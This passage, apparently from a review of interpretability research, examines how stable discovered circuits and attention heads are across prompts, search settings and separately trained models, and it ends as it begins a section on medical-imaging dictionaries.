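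A connection's score varies widely from prompt to prompt, even when researchers calculate it exactly. Méloux and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact score across prompts was often about half its mean. Exact scores require two runs of the model for each connection and prompt, or about 65 million runs for 1,000 prompts. Most researchers therefore use edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates all the scores at once from gradients (how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each activation). With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

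Averaging over prompts reduces this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 3% of the mean ($1/\sqrt{1000}$). This is precise enough to pick out the strongest connections, but not to rank two whose true averages differ by 1%.

### Resampled, fresh and paraphrased prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits change with the data in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They used three tasks, which were identifying the indirect object, giving a later year, and making a verb agree with a singular or plural noun. They found circuits mainly with EAP-IG, a more accurate version of EAP that averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and the clean prompt.

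They drew 100 bootstrap samples from each original dataset and used each one to search for a circuit. They did the same with newly generated datasets and with paraphrased prompts. The mean Jaccard index between circuits was 0.56 for bootstrap samples, 0.79 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.56 means 28% of each circuit's connections are missing from the other, while an index of 0.80 means 11% are missing.

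Rewording the prompts disturbs a circuit less than resampling the same prompts, which seems odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections vary with the sample, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording. But fresh datasets also contain sampling noise, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The averages also cover different experiments, because the team did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts. The table includes only the five combinations of model and task that all three averages cover.

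| Model and task | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, later year | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, later year | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect object | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, indirect object | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The gap is even wider on this fairer comparison. The subject-verb results had raised the bootstrap average, partly because the GPT-2 circuit for that task was the same single connection every time.

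Repeated prompts don't explain the gap either. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original prompts, some of them several times, but its average score varies about as much as the average over the same number of fresh prompts. Both averages vary by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of scores between prompts and $n$ is the number of prompts in the sample. Two bootstrap circuits should therefore differ about as much as two circuits from fresh datasets of the same size.

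The most likely explanation is that the original and fresh datasets differed in size or content. The paper doesn't give their sizes, but the indirect object results suggest that the datasets differed. The bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs for Llama, 69% for Llama-Instruct and 11% for GPT-2. Circuits from the original data, without resampling, had almost the same error rates (65%, 69% and 11%), while circuits from fresh datasets had much lower ones (15%, 22% and 3%). A fair test would use datasets of equal size from the same source for all three comparisons. Until someone runs that test, these figures are weak evidence that circuits withstand rewording better than resampling.

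The high error rates also matter because a circuit that disagrees with the model on two thirds of inputs does not explain the model's behaviour, so there is little to replicate. The 0.67 for GPT-2 small is more informative because those circuits were fairly accurate.

### Reducing the noise in the scores

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of variance. A circuit can change when researchers resample the prompts or when they rephrase them, and the faithfulness of one fixed circuit can vary from prompt to prompt. The paper proposes a new scoring method, CEAP, to reduce the variance from resampling.

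Both EAP-IG and CEAP move the input from the corrupted to the clean prompt in $K$ small steps. Let $a^k$ be an activation at step $k$ and $g^k$ the gradient of the output with respect to it. The two scores are

$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a^K - a^0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k$$

$$\text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

EAP-IG multiplies the activation's total change by the average gradient. CEAP multiplies the change in each step by the gradient at that step, then adds the results. Suppose an activation doesn't change in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 1, and rises by 2 in the second, where the gradient is 3. Its true effect is 2 × 3 = 6. CEAP gives 6, but EAP-IG gives 2 × 2 = 4. If another activation rises by 1 in each step with a constant gradient of 2.5, both methods give it 5. EAP-IG then ranks the two activations in the wrong order.

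Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP's score always ranks effects correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches, and that EAP-IG's does not. The parts of a real model also feed into one another, so the proof applies to it only approximately. They tested CEAP on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, searching for a circuit with each of four sets of 1,000 prompts drawn from about 10,000. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were about equally faithful. Better scoring can remove approximation error, but not real differences in a connection's effect from one prompt to another.

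Wu and colleagues consider the variation in faithfulness between prompts mostly harmless, because it comes from dividing by small numbers. They define faithfulness as the circuit's response to the change from corrupted to clean prompt, divided by the full model's response. If the model's response is 1.0 and the circuit's is 1.2, faithfulness is 1.2, close to the ideal of 1. If the responses are 0.01 and 0.21, faithfulness is 21, although the difference between them is still 0.2. On one real prompt, a circuit of 31 connections missed the ideal by 0.27, while some larger circuits missed it by about 80. Across prompts, the worst scores tended to occur where the full model barely responded, and the absolute differences between the two responses were usually smaller there.

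### Changing the settings

Changing the settings can alter a circuit more than resampling does. Méloux and colleagues searched for the indirect object circuit in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct under two combinations of settings. The resulting circuits had six and nine connections but shared only one, a Jaccard index of 0.07. Both circuits disagreed with the model on 69% of inputs, so the result shows two failed searches more than two rival explanations. The Llama circuits for the later-year task described earlier are stronger evidence, because they shared only three connections but were each right about 80% of the time.

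A low index can also result from a difference in size alone. In Llama without instruction tuning, two combinations of settings gave circuits of 7 and 448 connections, with an index of 0.016. This is the highest value possible for those sizes, so the large circuit must contain all of the small one.

Searches of GPT-2 small for the later-year task also kept finding circuits in the same small part of the network. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits while varying several settings at once. Only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared in any of them, and about half of those were in at least 10% of the circuits. A few connections appeared in nearly every circuit, but many varied from one circuit to the next. The most common connection, from a late MLP to the output, was in 92%.

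Some settings also change the question researchers are asking. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the numbers that encode each word, and varied the noise strength from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits was most erratic at a strength of about 0.2. Different components may matter at low and high noise, so two different circuits could both be correct.

The largest study of settings is *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026). Mahale asked whether two competent analysts who examine the same model with the same tool would write compatible statements about it, as technical documentation under the EU's AI Act would require. The study combined seven search methods, seven ways of switching off connections, four kinds of corrupted prompt, four measures of a circuit's quality, three thresholds, two versions of the prompts and five random samples of prompts. All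 the options came from published code, and Mahale published the plan before running the main experiment.

The study planned 18,480 combinations for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. One search method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations, and 7,561 of these produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers and whether it involves few or many components. Two randomly chosen circuits led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement was early layers and many components (41%), followed by late layers and few components (28%).

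The choice of quality measure made the biggest difference, but 59.4% of pairs still disagreed when the measure was fixed. Some disagreement between measures is legitimate, because comprehensiveness usually means how much the model loses without the circuit, while sufficiency usually means how well the circuit works alone. The backup heads in GPT-2 small show that these can differ. The choice of prompts hardly mattered. Fixing the random sample lowered disagreement by 0.1 percentage points, and fixing the prompt version lowered it by 0.8. This is compatible with the effect of resampling in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, because many of a circuit's connections can change while it stays mainly in the same part of the model.

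Circuit size accounts for much of the 73.2%. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and two circuits at those extremes have an index of at most 0.001, so the median index of 0.04 across all pairs is hard to interpret. Between circuits of equal size, statements differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of the same sizes, so the searches find something real about the model.

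But the 27.5% is an average across circuit sizes with very different results. All circuits of 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, while for circuits of 10 to 2,000 connections, the statements differed in 34% to 58% of pairs, depending on size. Discovered circuits led to more consistent statements than random ones up to 200 connections, but less consistent ones from 500 to 2,000. Random circuits that large include nearly every component, so they nearly always lead to the same statement.

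The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has published the plan for a replication on Pythia-160M but has not run it yet.

### Can different circuits be the same mechanism?

If two circuits differ only because of noise, using more prompts to find them should make them more similar. But if a model has several routes to the same answer, no amount of data will single out one circuit, and two circuits with little overlap may describe different but equally valid parts of one mechanism.

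Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested for this with a copying task. The model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten other words and then the first five again, and should continue with the sixth. The rule is the same whichever words the researchers choose. They built four sets of prompts, each using words from a different frequency range, and a control set that mixed words in their natural proportions. They generated three separate samples of each set and searched for a circuit on each sample in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

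ACDC searches for a circuit by starting with the whole network and removing connections one at a time if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold. When either of two routes can do the same job, removing one makes the other necessary, so small differences in the prompts can decide which route stays in the circuit.

The mean Jaccard index between circuits from different samples of the same frequency group ranged from 0.80 in the smallest model to 0.39 in the largest. It was 0.01 to 0.03 lower for circuits from different groups. Frequency reliably affected which connections the search kept, but repeating the search with another sample affected them far more.

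Makou and colleagues then tested whether these differences affect what the circuits do:

- They applied each circuit unchanged to another sample from the same frequency group. On average it was 99% to 102% as accurate as on its own sample, even though only about a quarter of the connections in the largest model appeared in all three circuits.
- They took the connections common to all five sets of prompts and added those found for only one set. The additions helped the other sets 81% to 97% as much as their own.
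- They kept only the connections found for at least three of the five sets. In all but the smallest model, these recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.

Circuits sometimes transferred better in one direction than the other. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, while circuits found with common words were 72% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for common words.

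They also checked that their tests could detect two mechanisms when two were present. They trained small models on a task with two rules, where an opening symbol determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. In six models, they confirmed that copying depended on the attention heads and memory on the MLPs. The index was 0.79 between circuits found for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

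This control makes it unlikely that the tests missed a large difference in the copying task. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement, which also varied only word frequency, gave similar results. The team concludes that the circuits perform the same computation, but this is harder to establish than whether they give the same answers. In another test, the researchers transferred the model's internal state at the final word from one prompt to a prompt in a different frequency group. The output followed the transferred state at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model. But this worked best in late layers, where the state may already contain the answer, so the test is weaker evidence about how the model computed it.

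The way researchers test a circuit can hide such differences. Many studies keep every output of any component that has at least one selected connection. Tested this way, the connections common to all five sets scored 22 to 85 percentage points higher in accuracy than when Makou and colleagues kept only the selected connections. Miller and colleagues found that results for the indirect object circuit were similarly sensitive to the test method.

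If Makou and colleagues are right in general, Mahale's conflicting statements might describe interchangeable parts of one mechanism. Mahale replies that the circuits in that study are not interchangeable. For each pair, Mahale compared which prompts the two circuits answered correctly, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of prompts on which the circuits are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but kappa was only 0.015.

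This is good evidence that Mahale's circuits aren't freely interchangeable, but it doesn't establish that they are different mechanisms. Their accuracy ranged from 51% to 95%, depending on circuit size. If a correct answer means preferring the right name to the wrong one, 51% is close to chance, and two circuits performing at chance will have unrelated errors. At 95% accuracy, two circuits would agree about 90% of the time by chance, so kappa depends on a few mistakes that may have little to do with the main mechanism.

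The circuits for the copying task transfer almost perfectly, but they might not pass this test either. In the four larger models, they were 88% to 96% accurate on average, and pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts. If their errors were unrelated, circuits this accurate would agree on about 79% to 92% of prompts, so their mistakes may be largely unrelated.

The two studies also varied different things. Makou and colleagues changed the words and used one search method with fixed settings, and their circuits performed well in all but the smallest model. Mahale changed the method and settings and kept many circuits that performed poorly. A direct test would apply the transfer tests only to Mahale's accurate circuits of similar size. If an early-layer circuit and a late-layer circuit were interchangeable, only the statements about them would conflict. Otherwise, at least one of the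 settings would be giving a misleading picture of the model.

### Does one task contain several mechanisms?

Averaging scores over all prompts makes sense only if the model processes them all the same way. Wu and colleagues tested this by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts built from different sentence templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompts fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none between circuits from different groups.

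This seems to conflict with the index of 0.80 for paraphrases. That index does not cover subject-verb agreement, but Wu and colleagues report that circuits also depend on the template in the indirect object and later-year tasks. However, Méloux and colleagues averaged over many prompts before selecting connections, which can hide differences between individual prompts.

The templates differ in wording and also in the position of the noun that the verb must agree with. In "The author from the villages", the verb must agree with the first noun, so the model has to carry information forward from an earlier word. In "The books that the author", the next verb must agree with "author", the last word, so the information is already where the model needs it. If this difference explains the two groups, they reflect different problems that share a name. Makou and colleagues changed how common the words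 are, which does not change this structure.

Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic. Since a task can have endless templates, they doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it or predict how an intervention will work on unfamiliar prompts. In one case, they intervened on a circuit found with one prompt, aiming to encourage plural verbs, but the same intervention encouraged singular verbs on another prompt. They also looked at models trained to use few connections. With fewer connections, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks. The extra overlap is therefore not good evidence that the templates had come to share a mechanism.

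In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) examine a case where the model really does use two mechanisms on one dataset. They mixed additions such as "10 + 50 =" with questions about which object is in which box, then searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the circuit's faithfulness, where 1 means it matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit.

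| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on additions | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Additions | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit and the box circuit each failed on the other task's prompts, but the mixed circuit did well on both. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the box circuit and 28% from both. So a circuit's high faithfulness on a dataset isn't evidence that one mechanism handles all of it.

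Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example with two or three people in the indirect object sentence, and found a circuit for each variant in up to three models. They tested the circuits unchanged on other variants and counted a failure only when the loss of faithfulness exceeded sampling noise. In 43 of 136 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's variant. In 86 pairs, only one did, and in 7, neither did.

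The seven pairs that failed both ways are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. A one-way failure may only mean that the harder variant needs everything the easier one needs and something more. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a circuit found mainly for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the reverse failed. Overlap between circuits was a poor predictor of transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways.

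*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) compares circuits without choosing a cut-off for connections. It keeps the scores of all connections and measures how similarly two sets of prompts rank them. Sun scored Gemma 2 2B on 64 kinds of addition, with one to eight digits in each number. Grouping kinds with a rank correlation of at least 0.6 gave about five families, with the longer number first in one and second in another. Moving the longer number from one position to the other could change accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, so the families correspond to some real difference in behaviour. The number of families still depends on the correlation threshold. There was only one at 0.4, and 80% of the families appeared between 0.58 and 0.79. A rank correlation also gives the thousands of connections that hardly matter as much weight as the few that do.

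Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts whose connections have similar scores, then finding a circuit for each group. This method separated different tasks perfectly, and it mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs that had failed both ways. But it produced circuits that clearly worked for one variant and not the other in only four of those seven pairs, and random grouping did so in two. For the other pairs, grouping by score was not consistently better than random grouping. Researchers who suspect that a task contains several mechanisms therefore still need to write the variants themselves and test each circuit on the others.

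## Do separately trained models form the same attention heads and circuits?

Two searches of the same model can find the same heads, even with different prompts or search settings. Retraining the model produces new heads, so researchers can only ask whether some of them do the same job as the old ones, form at the same stage of training, or lie in the same part of the network. Induction heads provide the best evidence that any mechanism recurs across separately trained models.

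### Induction heads

After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the logit of "sat", because "sat" followed "cat" the first time. This takes two heads in different layers. At "sat", the earlier head attends to the previous token and records that it was "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head attends to the token with that record, which is "sat", and copies it to the output. A one-layer model can't do this, because it has no earlier layer to make the record.

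Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 language models through training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. They count a head as an induction head if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's logit. Models of every size with more than one layer formed such heads. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) adds that the model must have multiple heads.

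The induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when the models also gained most of their in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measure in-context learning by how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th. When they changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the timing of the gain in in-context learning changed too.

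These results strongly support the claim that language models have heads that repeat earlier patterns. The evidence that these heads work the same way in every model is weaker, because Olsson and colleagues traced the two-head mechanism in small models but identified heads in large models by their behaviour. The evidence that induction heads cause most in-context learning is also strongest for small models without MLPs, and is mainly correlational for large models.

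Trott suggests why induction heads might recur when other mechanisms do not. They work on tokens, the units the model processes, and repeating earlier sequences directly helps predict the next token. That makes them an easy case, so their recurrence is little evidence that circuits for narrower tasks also recur.

### Networks that combine rearrangements

Small networks trained on mathematical tasks allow a stricter test, because researchers can list the possible solutions in advance. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine two elements of a group, such as the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. In that example, the network receives two rearrangements, $a$ and $b$, and must output the single rearrangement $ab$ that has the same effect as applying one after the other.

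Chughtai and colleagues found that the networks turn each rearrangement into a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and score every possible answer $c$ by

$$\text{logit}(c) \propto \mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

Here $\rho(a)$ is the matrix for $a$, $c^{-1}$ is the rearrangement that undoes $c$, and $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the numbers on the diagonal. If $c$ is correct, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which gives the highest possible score.

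A representation is a rule $\rho$ for turning group elements into matrices, and most groups have several. For adding hours on a clock, $\rho(a)$ could be a rotation by $30a$ or $150a$ degrees, and both give the right answer. The rearrangements of five objects have six basic representations that a network could use. The simplest, called "sign", depends only on whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps.

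Chughtai and colleagues found that the same algorithm fitted networks trained on seven mathematical groups, with two architectures and four seeds for each. But when they trained 50 networks on the group of permutations of five objects, changing only the seed, the networks differed in which representations they learned and how many. Most often a network learned two, usually "sign" and a four-dimensional one called "standard". Three others appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. The researchers conclude that the family of solutions is universal, but that which solutions a given network learns from it is somewhat arbitrary.

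It may be possible to predict how often a solution will appear across seeds without being able to predict which one a given network will learn. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) looks for the smallest set of vectors that each representation's matrices only rearrange among themselves. This set has two vectors for "sign", five for "standard" and 20 for the six-dimensional representation. Ranking the six representations by the size of this set gives the same order as ranking them by how often the 50 networks learned them. The three in the middle were about equally common, so the match there depends on small differences.

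*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) gives a rival account of the algorithm. It explains networks trained on the same task by cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. In both accounts, neurons specialise in one representation, but the accounts differ on what those neurons compute. Chughtai and colleagues have some direct support for the matrix account, because the network's loss fell by 70% when they replaced the neurons' output with the exact matrix products. Even so, the claim that all the networks share an algorithm depends on whether that algorithm has been described correctly.

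### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, has produced a similar dispute. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms in networks trained to add numbers modulo 59. Both place the numbers around a circle. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between them and works out the answer from the midpoint's direction. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the midpoint of 2 and 4 is in the direction of 3, and doubling that gives 6.

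The two algorithms give a possible answer $c$ different logits:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

$$\text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The constant $w$ sets the spacing of the numbers on the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza formula lowers the network's confidence when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish the sums 8 and 10. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different spacings. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer 33% of the time and three circles together 91%.

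Zhong and colleagues moved networks from one algorithm to the other by varying how much attention could depend on the input. Networks with fixed attention tended to learn Pizza, and those with ordinary attention tended to learn Clock. Wider networks needed more input-dependent attention before they switched to Clock, and some networks seemed to mix the two algorithms. Because these experiments changed the architecture as well as the seed, they are less direct evidence about retraining than Chughtai and colleagues' 50 seeds. The two algorithms also cover only a minority of the networks, since only 34% of those with one layer, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four, arranged the numbers in clear circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

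Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm. They downloaded a network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues, grouped the neurons that use the same circle, and analysed the inputs to each group together. In both networks, the inputs formed a flat disc, as the Pizza algorithm predicts, because it simply adds the positions of the two numbers. They therefore conclude that the Clock algorithm doesn't arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds one algorithm in both kinds of network, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining several pieces of partial information about it.

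But the outputs of Zhong and colleagues' two example networks differ. On a scale where 1 means the distance between the two numbers being added has no effect on the correct answer's logit, the Clock network scored 0.85 and the Pizza network 0.17. The networks could therefore share a representation in one layer and still convert it into answers differently. This difference may not matter for a general theory of how networks add, but it does matter for predicting which sums a particular network will get wrong.

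### Matching heads across 1,210 language models

For language models, nobody can list the possible solutions in advance, so researchers compare the heads directly. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) does this for 26 configurations, with 1,210 models in total. Twenty-four of the configurations are small models that differ in the number of layers (two, four or eight), the number of heads per layer (eight or 16), whether they have MLPs, and which of two training algorithms was used. Each was trained from 50 seeds. The other two are GPT-2 small with each algorithm, trained from five seeds each.

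On any prompt, a head produces a table of how much each token attends to itself and to each earlier token. The tokens are the same for every model, so these tables can be compared without aligning the models' coordinates. Bali and colleagues compared a head's table with that of every head in the same layer of another model, averaged each pair's cosine similarity over 100 prompts, and kept the highest average. A head's stability is the mean of these highest averages over all the other retrained models. A stability of 1 means each of those models has a head in that layer with the same attention pattern.

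In the model with eight layers, eight heads per layer and MLPs, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose in the last layers. Other deep models also had their least stable layer around the middle, and the gap between the most and least stable layers grew with depth. Letting heads match heads in other layers raised the scores only slightly. Most of the best matches came from the same layer, though in the middle of the model more came from neighbouring layers.

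The scoring method may explain some of the dip. Bali and colleagues found that middle-layer heads were also the least similar to other heads in their own layer. If all the heads in a layer have nearly the same pattern, each is easy to match in another model, while a distinctive head matches well only if the other model has that particular head too. A useful baseline for the best-match score would be the head's average similarity to all the heads in the other model's layer.

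Stability also depends on prompt length, and it fell sharply as prompts grew from five to 50 words. Part of that drop may come from the score itself, because the first token can attend only to itself and so every head agrees there. If two heads each attend to a single token at a time and agree only at the first position, their similarity is $1/n$ for a prompt of $n$ tokens, which is 0.2 for five tokens and 0.02 for 50. A stability of 0.70 can therefore reflect different levels of agreement at different prompt lengths, so comparisons on the same prompts are more informative.

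One such comparison is between the training algorithms Adam and AdamW. AdamW adds a form of weight decay, shrinking the weights slightly at each step. AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the eight- and 12-layer models with MLPs and in all the models without them, and it typically left prediction quality almost unchanged. Bali and colleagues suspect that large weights cause instability. In all 18 configurations with four or more layers, layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. The strength of this link varied widely between models, with correlations from −0.03 to −0.96. Weight decay might also raise the score by making heads within a layer more alike, which the same baseline would reveal.

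Bali and colleagues also switched off each head in turn and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In later layers, unstable heads tended to matter more than stable ones. Bali and colleagues suggest that the most critical components may be the hardest to replicate, but the correlations within each layer were small and noisy. The result is still a reason not to assume that unstable heads are unimportant, even though unstable dictionary features mostly seemed unimportant in Gerasimov and colleagues' tests.

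The residual stream scored higher than the heads, but Bali and colleagues measured it on a different scale, so the size of the gap means little. They used centred kernel alignment, which compares models by how similar each one's activations are from one prompt to another. Rotating the activations does not change the score. The result fits McCann's finding that a rotation brings the activations of retrained models close together, even though individual features match only partly.

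### The same stage of training, but not the same layer

Bali and colleagues compared finished models, but researchers need copies saved during training to find out when heads form. The main source of these copies is PolyPythias, a collection of 50 training runs that van der Wal and colleagues released in 2025. Trott used nine seeds from this collection at each of four model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, to study heads that attend to the previous token.

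Trott ran the models on ten stories and measured the share of each head's attention that went to the previous token. For the head with the highest share in each model, a single curve fitted to all seeds and sizes explained 95% of the variation over training. The curve rose between about 500 and 2,000 training steps, out of 143,000. In larger models, the share started rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

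The growth curves of paired models had an average correlation of 0.99 when the models were the same size and 0.95 when they were different sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise once and stay high will correlate strongly, so these figures are weaker evidence than they look. The narrow window in which the heads formed is better evidence, though it could partly reflect the Pythia models' shared data and similar training procedure.

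The layer of these heads was less consistent, and in the smallest model it was either 3 or 4. Rivière and Trott (2025) found the same split in *Start Making Sense(s)*, a study of how models tell apart the meanings of a word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" (food) and "friendly lamb" (an animal). They looked for heads that attend from "lamb" to the word before it, and checked whether that attention grew as the model got better at separating the meanings.

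They repeated this on all nine seeds of the 14-million-weight model, at 154 points in training. In every seed, the largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to the clarifying word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

The position recurs to within one layer across the nine seeds, which agrees with Bali and colleagues' finding that middle-layer heads often match heads in neighbouring layers. If each of the model's six layers were equally likely, all nine seeds would fall within the same two neighbouring layers only about once in 4,000 tries.

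The two Pythia studies are probably not independent, though, because they may have tracked some of the same heads. In the standard version of the model, the strongest head for word meanings also attends to the previous token in general. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", this head mostly attended to "of" instead of "friendly".

Rivière and Trott also disabled the attention of two heads in the standard model, which made it worse at separating meanings. They did not repeat this on the other seeds, so the evidence that the heads recur is based only on where they attend. In the standard 410-million-weight model, disabling six selected heads had a much smaller effect, perhaps because other heads do similar work.

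### Algorithms that outlast their heads

The language model studies above follow single heads, but a circuit could survive even if its heads do not. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, had already found that this happens within single training runs. They searched for circuits for four tasks, including the indirect object task, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, at many points over 300 billion tokens of training.

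Individual heads gained and lost roles during training. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 began copying names after 4 billion training tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Another head, in layer 5, predicted the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this role near the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 gained it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed fairly steady throughout.

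Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed too. They divided the indirect object circuit into three steps and measured, for each step, how much of the total effect came from the expected type of head. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly produce the answer. Once the circuit had formed, the share stayed stable for the rest of training in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights.

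This test was likely to find some stability, because Tigges and colleagues reselected the heads at each point based on what they did. One head replacing another could not by itself lower the score. But the score would have fallen if the model had switched to a method that didn't use these types of head, so the result is good evidence that the general method persisted.

The circuits differed in some parts. The larger models used duplicate-token heads, but Pythia-160M did not. All the Pythia circuits included heads that lower the logits of names already mentioned. In GPT-2 small these heads suppress the right name, but in Pythia they help by suppressing the wrong one.

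Tigges and colleagues had only one training run per model size, so they couldn't tell whether such differences came from the size or the seed. Later work by Bali and colleagues, Trott, and Rivière and Trott found that simple attention patterns recur across seeds at about the same stage of training, but did not search for whole circuits in retrained models. Repeating the indirect object analysis on all nine seeds of Pythia-160M would show whether the missing duplicate-token heads are typical of that size or specific to one run.

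### Which description recurs?

The function of attention heads is what recurs most reliably across separately trained models, at least for simple operations such as attending to the previous token or continuing a repeated sequence (the job of induction heads). Researchers chose these functions in advance because they expected most models to need them. Bali and colleagues instead took every head in a model and looked for its counterpart in other models. In the middle layers, the best match was often only approximate. These results can both be true because many heads have no known function. There is therefore good evidence that language models have induction heads, but it doesn't follow that most heads have equivalents in other models.

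The timing is also similar across models, but mostly only when measured as a rough number of training tokens. Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads in Pythia formed soon after 2 billion tokens, close to the range that Olsson and colleagues had reported for other models. This makes it less likely that the timing is peculiar to Pythia.

Heads with the same role appear only at roughly the same position in separately trained models. For the smallest Pythia, it is reasonable to predict that the word-meaning heads will be around the middle of the model, but predicting layer 3 would be wrong for about half of the seeds. The exact component does not recur in any useful sense, and a role can move from one head to another even within a single model during training.

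All of this evidence on seeds comes from small models, the largest with 410 million weights. Developers rarely release several training runs of the same model, so for most larger models outsiders cannot check which parts of a circuit would reappear after retraining.

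## Do findings hold in another hospital or another laboratory?

Several things change at once between one hospital or laboratory and another, and few researchers have tested whether findings still hold after those changes. A search of arXiv for dictionaries trained on pathology, chest X-ray, mammography and multi-site imaging models found three that researchers had applied unchanged to images from elsewhere. It found no such test of a circuit. The search did not cover models of health records.

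### Dictionaries applied to images from elsewhere

Other medical dictionaries have each been tested on only one dataset. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) evaluated theirs on a single collection of chest X-rays. *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) reports a check of "generalizability", but the check compares two versions of one model on the same mammograms.

The three direct tests are in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026), *GeoSAE* (Nerrise, Yin and colleagues, 2026) and *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues, 2026). None of them refitted the dictionary.

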